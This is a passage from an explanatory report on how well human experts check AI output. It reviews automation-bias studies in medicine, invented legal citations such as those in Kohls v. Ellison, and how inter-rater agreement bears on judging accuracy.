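| 6 to 10 years | 42%, 27% | 67%, 83% |
| 11 years or more | 56%, 36% | 71%, 87% |

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors lost 20 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong, while the other groups lost between 15 and 18. Hedman and colleagues still write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. This fits their index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for the students (values above 1 mean that the AI is misleading people), but it doesn't fit the accuracy figures.

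The most experienced group caught about twice as many errors as the students, 36% compared with 17%. Much of that lead came from recognising more of the three eardrums on their own, before they saw any advice. They may also have been slightly better at resisting wrong advice, since they lost about a third of their right answers and the students lost about half. However, the comparison is weak because the group had only 34 members and the test used only three photographs.

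Across all groups, participants had initially diagnosed these three eardrums correctly 322 times, and they switched to a wrong answer in 174 of those cases, or 54%. Some of these switches were due to inconsistency rather than the AI, since participants also abandoned 9% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them. The three photographs were also harder than the rest, which probably made answers to them less stable. Even so, 54% is far above 9%, and participants' average confidence on these photographs stayed at 3.2 out of 6 while their accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

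Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real AI system that had worked well in development but did badly on images from a hospital, getting only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands right. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each received three examinations at random. They first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict.

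When the AI was wrong, the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and the students' from 59% to 49%. When it was right, the qualified group's accuracy rose from 51% to 65%, and the students' from 44% to 57%. The qualified radiographers therefore lost less accuracy from bad advice and gained about as much from good advice. They also reported changing their minds less often, after 19% of the AI's verdicts compared with 33% for the students.

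If that pattern is real, experience helped the radiographers judge when to follow the AI's advice, which is more useful than a general reluctance to follow it. But Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The participants also read the images on their own devices, which were mobile phones in 40 of 94 cases.

A small study of autism diagnosis instead suggests general reluctance. For the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to read notes about children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. In half of the cases, an AI tool underlined relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

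| | AI suggestion wrong | AI suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0 of 4 decisions correct | 11 of 16 correct |
| Clinicians with completed training | 4 of 6 correct | 9 of 16 correct |

The trained clinicians did better than the trainees when the tool was wrong but slightly worse when it was right, as one would expect if they gave all its suggestions less weight. Leroy and colleagues report that this interaction is statistically significant, but it rests on ten decisions with wrong advice, and the contrast would look much weaker if two of those had gone differently. For one of the two children with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, so anyone who read the notes closely had an unusually strong reason to overrule it.

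### Does experience predict who gains from AI?

A larger experiment examined how much radiologists gain from AI overall, rather than how they respond to planted errors. It involved 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford University's health system. Each radiologist read 60 cases and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a fractured rib or fluid around the lungs. For some of the cases, they could also see the AI's estimates.

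The researchers measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment effect is the error without AI minus the error with it. If the correct probability is 90, and a radiologist would say 60 without AI and 75 with it, the error falls from 30 to 15, so the treatment effect is 15. A negative treatment effect means the AI increased the radiologist's error.

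Averaged over all 15 findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. These effects are small partly because errors without AI were already fairly small, averaging between 6 and 14 points. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6. The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, so it would be useful to know in advance which ones it would help.

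The researchers tried three characteristics that a hospital could easily look up: whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. They combined these in a statistical model to predict which radiologists would gain more and which would gain less. Those predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and the others gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so a modest difference is possible, but the model's predictions were no better than chance.

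Skill did not predict the gain from AI either, even though weaker radiologists have more room to improve. A careless analysis of the same data seems to show that the weakest gain the most, because it uses the same X-rays to measure both skill and the benefit of AI. Suppose a good radiologist happens to miss a fracture when reading an X-ray without AI. They will probably spot it on a second reading, with or without AI. In the careless analysis, the miss makes the radiologist look weak and the AI look helpful.

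This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. The error measured without AI is used both as the measure of skill and in the subtraction that gives the treatment effect, so any luck in it shifts both in the same direction.

The researchers avoided the problem by measuring error without AI on one set of X-rays and the benefit from AI on another, so an unlucky miss in the first set couldn't affect the measured benefit. When they used the same X-rays for both, each extra point of error without AI seemed to bring an extra 0.36 points of benefit, a highly significant result. With separate X-rays, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

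The more skilled radiologists were still more accurate when using AI. Those with the smallest errors without AI had an average error of about 8 points with it, compared with about 15 for those with the largest. A hospital that wants accurate reports should therefore still prefer its better readers, though it can't assume that AI will help them more or less than their colleagues.

Radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but got worse by about 17 when it was off by more than 80. The researchers conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They caution that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the advice, because a real AI system tends to err on particular kinds of cases.

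Such large errors were rare, with 371 judgments in the worst category and more than 176,000 in the best. The comparison by years of experience averages over all these judgments, so it mostly reflects how radiologists used good advice and doesn't contradict the finding that very experienced radiologists catch more planted errors.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, used only cases where the AI was right. They showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in emergency departments in Türkiye. On X-rays with a subtle collapsed lung, the doctors initially answered 339 times that there was none. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases. The AI significantly changed decisions at every level of seniority. This is encouraging for reducing missed diagnoses, but the study can't show which doctors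 would catch an AI error because the AI made none.

### Three quantities that experience affects differently

A doctor can do well at resisting wrong advice, improving with AI or giving accurate final answers without doing well at the other two. The ear infection experiment measured all three in the same people.

| Clinical experience | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall gain from AI | Final accuracy with AI |
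|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 17% | 10 points | 74% |
| 5 years or less | 24% | 12 points | 73% |
| 6 to 10 years | 27% | 11 points | 75% |
| 11 years or more | 36% | 11 points | 80% |

The catch rate doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while the gain from AI hardly changes. The most experienced doctors have the highest final accuracy, mainly because they were also the most accurate without AI.

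A little arithmetic shows why the catch rate has so little influence on the gain. The overall gain is the improvement on cases with right advice, weighted by how common they are, minus the loss on cases with wrong advice, weighted in the same way. For the most experienced doctors that is

(18/21 × 16) − (3/21 × 20) = 13.7 − 2.9,

or about 11 points. If they had lost only half as much on the three misleading photographs, their overall gain would have risen by just 1.4 points. An experiment that measures only the overall gain could easily miss a large difference in how well people catch errors.

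The gain also doesn't show whether checked output is better than the AI's output alone, which is what an organisation relying on a checker needs to know. It shows only whether a doctor does better with AI than without. The invented ear infection system was right on 18 of 21 photographs, or 86%. Every group did better with it than without it, but none matched its accuracy. The most experienced doctors wrongly rejected 13% of its correct diagnoses. Because the system made six correct diagnoses for every wrong one, they would have had to catch 78% of its errors to offset these mistakes, but they caught 36%.

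Studies that compare experts with non-experts often measure different things, which helps explain why their conclusions vary so much. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. In nine studies, including the experiment with 140 radiologists, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree. It helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two. (These add up to 17, although the review's discussion gives 16.)

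Each study also defined "expert" in its own way. Most went by years of experience or level of training, so a newly qualified specialist doctor could be an expert in one study and a junior in another. A study that found no difference may also have been too small to detect one. Half of the 45 studies had 86 participants or fewer, often divided among several groups.

The results on attitudes are a little more consistent. In four of the five studies that measured them, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful. Experts also followed its recommendations less often in five of ten studies, while the other five found no clear relationship between expertise and following recommendations. Two studies, including the one by Gaube and colleagues, found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

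Jackson and colleagues suggest that these findings are connected because expertise mainly affects how readily people accept advice, and whether accepting it helps depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. On average, experts trust AI less and also need it less. An expert who is more accurate than the system loses little by ignoring it, while a much less accurate beginner would do better to follow it, even though some of its advice will be wrong.

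General scepticism would explain the autism study, where the trained clinicians did better with wrong advice and worse with right advice. It fits the ear infection and radiography experiments less well, because it would have reduced the benefit of right advice, and the more experienced participants improved at least as much as the others when the AI was right. They may instead have been better at judging individual cases, although neither experiment was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

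*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) shows another reason experts may seem to gain less. Its 106 radiologists were already highly accurate on most cases, so even perfect advice could not have raised their scores much. The 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine had more room to improve. A small gain among experts in such a study reflects the difficulty of the test as much as their attitude to AI.

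### How far do these results apply to real work?

Experimenters need plenty of AI errors to measure how people respond to them. Wrong suggestions made up 14% of the cases in the ear infection experiment, 25% in the one with radiologists and other doctors, 30% of the main set of mammograms and 43% of the examinations in the radiography study. Systems used in hospitals are hopefully wrong less often. If errors are much rarer, a checker might see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and may catch a smaller share of errors than people did during an hour of frequent errors.

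Planted errors can also differ from real ones. Twelve of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used simulated AI, which lets researchers give everyone the same wrong advice but may produce mistakes that no real system would make. An invented error could be easier to spot because it is absurd, or harder because someone designed it to be plausible. Real systems may also fail on the same cases that doctors find hard. If so, a senior doctor's advantage depends on whether they can handle those cases, and their accuracy on ordinary ones is a poor guide to that.

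Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinics. In the others, participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong, which might have made them less careful. They also lacked much of what a doctor normally has, such as a colleague to ask or a patient to examine again. Only one study followed people's decisions over time, so the review can't show whether experienced doctors learn a system's weaknesses or gradually stop looking for them.

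The studies that show the clearest effect of experience are among the smallest. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which rules out those of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, 21 clinicians assessing children for autism and nine people reading brain scans. Their reason was that a few people can't represent a whole profession, however many images each one reads. If one of three very experienced readers is unusually stubborn, the whole group looks hard to mislead.

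Only three of the 45 studies used language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through diagnostic problems with or without access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Jackson and colleagues list this trial among the nine in which experts and non-experts benefited to a similar degree, but the average gain was only two points. The doctors' main problem was making poor use of good answers rather than accepting bad ones.

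Sánchez cites a trial in which deliberately wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors with training in AI. The breast imaging simulation that groups BI-RADS categories together also included deliberately wrong interpretations from a language model, and it counted an answer as automation bias if the doctor repeated the model's mistake. All its participants were trainees, so it can't show whether a senior radiologist would have done better.

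Results from medical images may not carry over to written advice. Twenty-nine of the 45 studies used images or video, and Jackson and colleagues point out that reading an image depends heavily on searching it, while other diagnostic work depends more on reasoning. A radiologist can look at the scan and form an opinion before reading the AI's suggestion, but someone who checks a legal argument written by a language model usually starts from the argument. In the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, the legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found nothing unsound in either answer. Twenty more years of practice might help a lawyer notice a missing precedent, but these medical experiments give little idea of how often.

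## Does checking take knowledge of the field, of the AI system, or something else?

A lawyer may know every important precedent in a field without knowing that a chatbot can invent one, and someone who does know this may not notice when a chatbot misreads a real case. Either could expose an invented case by searching for its name in a legal database, but they would have to make the effort to check.

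Writers on oversight disagree about what a checker needs most. Some think domain expertise is enough, because only a person who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer. Others think the checker also needs system knowledge, which means knowing how the particular AI system works, where it tends to fail and how reliable its stated confidence is. The habit of comparing outputs with a source that doesn't depend on the AI may matter more than either. Some evidence supports each view, mainly because each approach catches errors that the others miss.

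### What domain expertise catches

Domain expertise is most valuable when an answer is fluent and relevant but contains an error that only someone who understands the subject would notice. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about scientific papers. It searches the papers for relevant sentences and passes them to Mixtral, a small open-source language model, which writes the answer. Ten scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. They had between 10 and 45 years of research experience, and because they had written the papers themselves, it is hard to imagine better-qualified checkers.

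All ten found incorrect answers without prompting. One asked what a diffractive optic is. The answer said that it modifies light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, but left out diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name. Another asked about a safety system that engages only in a crash, and saw that the answer didn't account for the fact that a crash isn't normal operation. A reader from outside the field could easily be satisfied with both answers.

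Knowledge of language models is no substitute for knowledge of the field. Two domain experts and a language model developer examined 68 answers and labelled the problems they saw, to draw up a list of error types before the test. Of the 49 labels, 20 came from both the experts and the developer, 15 only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. The developer noted that an answer about testing a set of microphones lacked crucial information. A domain expert named the missing test and explained that most of the lessons about improving the equipment had come from it and others like it.

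But although the ten scientists could detect a misdescribed optical principle, most of them didn't check whether a cited article had the right authors, journal or page numbers. Only one set out to check whether the citations in the answers were correct. Others came across mistakes by accident, as when a scientist noticed errors in their own name.

Experts can also find it hard to turn what they know into instructions for someone or something else. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to give lecturers teaching advice. The team used a second language model to score the chatbot's replies against written criteria. The developers had drafted these criteria from general advice online. They realised the criteria were too generic and asked experts in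 teaching to improve them in 90-minute workshops.

Several experts struggled with the task. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of whether the criteria would lead the judge to give high scores to the right things. They began to fully understand the judge's role only when they saw sample scores with its explanations. They could then point to scores they disagreed with, and they clarified some wording, adjusted the scales and added context. Their changes remained small, partly because they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to test their edits.

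The workshops offer some evidence that checking takes both domain expertise and knowledge of the system. The developers needed the experts to describe good teaching advice, and the experts needed to see the system at work before they could describe it usefully. Szymanski and colleagues observed only one team, and experts who had used such AI judges before might have found the task easier.

### What system knowledge adds

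Knowing how an AI system fails helps a checker decide where to look. A scientist who knows that language models make up references has a reason to check them, even when everything else in an answer seems right. In the second part of their sessions, the NASA scientists worked through a checklist of 34 questions based on errors the system had made before. Their knowledge of materials or aircraft noise hadn't changed, but the number who reported that the system had made up citation details rose from one to eight, according to the study's summary table (only five appear in its text).

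Looking at the answers a second time may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because the scientists found few new errors of most other kinds at the checklist stage. None of them found additional invented numbers, for example. But the result comes from ten people and a small model, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply fully to more powerful commercial systems.

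There is weaker evidence that general knowledge of AI helps people check its output than that knowing where a particular system fails does. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could usually change their answer.

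Horowitz and Kahn expected a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially prone to overestimate their understanding. They predicted that people with the least AI background would avoid AI advice, those with a moderate background would rely on it too much, and those with the most would come closest to the right level of reliance. They measured background with questions about familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications).

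| Measure of AI background | Chance of switching after AI advice: lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance on AI therefore rose with a little background and fell with more. On these figures, a short introduction to AI could make people less careful.

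The curve is much less certain at high levels of AI background than at low ones. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined 0-to-1 scale. The published coefficients give a 16% chance of switching only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores participants reached, the predicted chance is about 19%, so the people with the most AI background relied on the AI about as much as those with the least.

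Switching answers isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, so it was right about half the time. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who swaps one guess for another hasn't shown automation bias, which means ignoring good evidence.

One finding does suggest that AI background improved people's choices. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where participants who did poorly in practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or from a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

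A follow-up compared people who had much more training with the aircraft task's original participants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft was clear enough to identify, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. (The study also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of a larger set of rounds that includes correct advice.)

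The cadets scored higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but that doesn't seem to explain their advantage. The estimates adjust for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, and AI background had no detectable effect of its own. West Point's training in AI or in military decisions may have helped in ways the scale didn't capture. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and may have taken an aircraft identification task more seriously.

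The cadets did pay attention to information about the particular adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to the description couldn't help anyone in this experiment, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. It should be useful in real work, where a well-tested system usually is more accurate.

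Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that the cadets' training hadn't made them more willing to accept it. This figure is hard to interpret because the totals suggest that it includes rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed isn't rejecting its advice, so 45% is not a false override rate.

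Doctors with training in language models can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

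The physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

Those averages understate the harm done by wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the 14.4-point difference in top diagnoses came entirely from the other half, where it would be about 29 points. Physicians in the second group would then have been right in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors.

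The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because Qazi and colleagues didn't include an untrained group.

A rule that requires only "AI training" for checkers therefore leaves open the most important choice, which is whether to teach them about AI in general or about the errors a particular system makes. A general course might explain that language models can produce false statements that sound confident. The NASA checklist directed people to specific places where this system had gone wrong, such as page numbers and author names, and they found errors there that they had overlooked minutes earlier.

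### Comparing the output with an independent source

In 2024, Minnesota was defending a law against using deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or recordings of people) to influence elections. In the case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, the state submitted an expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

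Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He had put "[cite]" in his notes to remind himself to add references, and believed the model had treated this as an instruction to supply them. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. She noted in her order that Hancock usually verified citations with reference software for academic articles, but hadn't done so for the court.

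Hancock does not seem to have lacked knowledge. He was an expert on the declaration's subject, and as someone who studies AI and misinformation, he had ample opportunity to learn that language models make things up. He also knew how to check references and normally did. The opposing lawyers, who had no comparable expertise in deception research, raised the problem after they couldn't find one of the cited articles.

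False citations have become common in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, most often citations. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. More filings than that must contain such errors, since the database includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

An invented citation is usually easy to expose. A checker can search for the title, or look up the journal issue and see what appears on the pages given. This takes effort but not specialist knowledge, so a trainee or an assistant could do it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could do part of it by comparing citations with digital libraries.

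But the source has to be independent of the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer tried to verify one of his citations by asking ChatGPT whether the cited case was real, and it wrongly answered that it was.

Looking things up also has an advantage over general suspicion, because it can raise the catch rate without causing many false overrides. When only 2% of outputs are wrong, a checker who overrides 3% of the correct ones adds more errors than they remove, even if they catch every wrong output. But at the same error rate, a checker who searches a database and wrongly rejects only one genuine citation in a thousand needs to catch just 4.9% of the invented ones to remove more errors than they add. The false override rate won't be zero, since a database may lack an old or obscure article, but a careful checker would look elsewhere before deleting the citation.

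A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers some more general support for this approach. It found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can instead increase misplaced trust.

But comparing output with a source has limits that don't show up in the citation cases. One of the NASA scientists asked how diffractive optics are made but got an answer about their properties and uses. The scientist considered most of it true, so someone who checked each sentence against a textbook might have approved the whole answer. In many other cases, a source exists but the checker needs domain expertise to use it.

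| Error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The cited article doesn't exist | A search for its title |
| The article exists but doesn't support the claim | Reading it, with enough domain expertise to follow the argument |
| The answer leaves out the paper's main point | Knowing the paper, or reading all of it |
| The system reports that a paper contains no numerical results when they are in a table | Opening the paper, perhaps after learning that the system handles tables badly |
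| Every statement is true but answers a different question | Rereading the question, sometimes with domain expertise to see the difference |

Comparing AI output with a source is most useful for claims that someone else has already recorded, such as a citation, a date, a dose or a quotation. It is least useful for judgments, where there is no recorded answer to look up and checkers have to supply their own. A radiologist, for example, can compare an AI's report with the scan, but has to interpret the scan to do so.

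### Why people who can check often don't

Hancock knew how to check references but didn't, and more training in deception research or language models would not have fixed that. An organisation that finds errors in checked work should therefore ask whether its checkers were unable to find them or had too little time or reason to look.

The time needed to find an error grows as errors become rarer. Suppose it takes *t* minutes to check one item, a share *e* of items are wrong, and the check catches a share *c* of those. On average, finding one error takes

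*t* / (*e* × *c*) minutes.

If each citation takes three minutes to check and the check always works, a checker finds an error every 15 minutes on average when 20% of citations are false. When 2% are false, the average is one every two and a half hours. A lawyer who spends an afternoon confirming 50 genuine citations may reasonably feel the time was wasted, even though the next false one could lead to a court penalty.

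Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense if checkers adjust their effort to how often they find errors, but checking less is dangerous when the rare error is serious.

Checking can also be so tedious that experts stop doing it. The team that built the teaching chatbot initially asked its experts to rate whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each score. This proved too laborious, so the developers took over, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how the experts would judge. That saved the experts' time but lost some of their expertise. The NASA scientists also found their 34-question checklist tiring, although it revealed errors they had missed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that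 the scientists had ignored citations partly because they didn't know that models often invent them, and partly because verifying bibliographic details is a burden in a time-limited session.

A checker who can't recognise a wrong answer needs training in the field, or a colleague who has it. Someone who knows the field but not the system needs examples of the system's past errors and updates when a new version behaves differently. Szymanski and colleagues' experts would also have benefited from seeing new scores immediately after changing a criterion. Checkers who compare an output with an independent source need access to that source, which could mean a subscription to a legal database, the original scan or the full text of the papers the AI summarised.

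A checker with the necessary knowledge and access also needs enough time to use them. In the Qazi trial, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, enough to consult a reference work. The people identifying aircraft had at most ten seconds for their first answer. An employer can estimate the time required by multiplying the number of claims in a typical output by the minutes it takes to verify one. If checking would take 90 minutes and the schedule allows ten, the employer can reduce the workload, have software or an assistant verify the citations, or limit the check to the claims that would do most harm if wrong, but it shouldn't record the output as fully checked.

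Giving people a reason to check is harder. Hancock signed his declaration under penalty of perjury, so the threat of punishment is evidently not always enough. The opposing lawyers had a more immediate reason, because finding a false citation would help their clients. An organisation could imitate this by asking one person to look for faults in someone else's work. It could also tell checkers which errors they caught and missed, so that the effort doesn't seem pointless.

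Checkers also need permission to act on what they find. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system that killed three people in 2003. The system's errors in identifying aircraft and missiles contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the resulting mistakes, which are not a sign of bias in the individual operator.

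## What happens to the check when qualified people disagree?

Even a checker with the knowledge, time and authority to overrule an AI system may reject an output that an equally qualified colleague would have accepted. They might disagree about the answer, as when two pathologists look at the same slide and only one sees cancer. People can also disagree about who is entitled to give the answer. A pathologist and a statistician might each think the decision is theirs when a hospital asks whether a cancer-detection program is accurate enough to use. Another slide may settle the first argument but is unlikely to settle the second, because the pathologist and the statistician also disagree about whose reading of the evidence counts.

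### What does agreement reveal about accuracy?

Inter-rater agreement is how often two or more people who judge the same cases independently give the same verdict. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)², because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So

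agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. They will disagree on the other 18%, almost one question in five.

The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. If *A* is the agreement rate, then *p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2, so 75% agreement implies that each judge is right about 85% of the time. Suppose an employer tests a perfect checker by comparing their verdicts with those of one such judge. Each time the judge is wrong, the mistake is counted against the checker, who therefore appears to be only about 85% accurate.

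| Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of each judge, and the apparent accuracy of a perfect checker |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 60% | 72% |

These figures assume that every question has one right answer and that both judges are equally accurate, do better than guessing, and find every question equally hard. If one judge is perfect and the other is right 75% of the time, they also agree on 75% of questions, and the agreement rate doesn't reveal which judge is perfect. When questions have many possible answers, two wrong judges rarely give the same one, so agreement is close to *p*², and 75% agreement implies an accuracy of about 87%.

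The least realistic assumption is that judges' mistakes are unrelated. Judges tend to get the same hard cases wrong, and people who trained together may share a misconception. Two judges who make all the same mistakes will always agree, however inaccurate they are.

High agreement can also mean very little when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who say "no" to 90% of the questions without reading them agree 82% of the time, exactly as often as the two good judges above. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as kappa (κ):

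κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges who don't read the questions get 0. The good judges get 0.64 if "yes" and "no" are equally common, because chance alone would then produce 50% agreement.

The number of categories also affects how to interpret an agreement rate. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated how much of each lung tumour carried a protein called PD-L1. Any two of them agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61, which implies that they would have agreed about 36% of the time by chance. On an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.5.

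*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) shows why agreement rates are worth correcting for chance. Two clinicians reviewed labels that GPT-5.2 had given to 80 health queries, and both found the label reasonable for 92–95% of the queries. The paper describes this as genuine consensus. But the clinicians approved about 97% of the labels overall, so both would have approved about 94% even if their objections had fallen at random. The labels may well have been good, but the agreement rate can't show whether these clinicians would recognise a bad one.

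### How often do professionals agree?

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose 60 biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists supplied the reference standard. They read every slide independently, then discussed the cases on which they differed. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how they looked at these slides through a shared microscope until they reached a consensus.

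The participants matched the panel in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement was lowest for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. It was much higher for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and for invasive cancer.

| Panel's diagnosis | Participants who agreed | Panel members' first readings that agreed | Pathologists who agreed with their own earlier reading |
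|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% | not given |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

The last column comes from earlier research, cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, in which pathologists saw the same material again after six months. They confirmed their own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, so much of the disagreement may come from each pathologist's own inconsistency rather than from rival schools of thought. An editorial quoted in Clinical Lab Products' *Study Examines Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsies* gives another reason. Breast tissue varies continuously from normal to cancerous, but doctors need distinct categories to choose a treatment, so some biopsies will fall close to the line wherever doctors draw it.

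Agreement in everyday practice is probably higher than 75%, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4–10% of biopsies in practice. Participants also saw only one slide per case and couldn't ask for more.

All three panel members initially agreed on only 75% of the cases. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients better than the participants' diagnoses do. They also tried a different reference standard, which used the participants' most common diagnosis in the 17 cases where the panel had at first been divided and then settled on a different diagnosis. This barely changed the results.

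Doctors also disagree when they grade AI output. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, physicians judged whether sample answers met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. A rough calculation puts kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, at about 0.37. The HealthBench developers reported lower agreement, 55–75%, apparently because their measure gives extra weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts.

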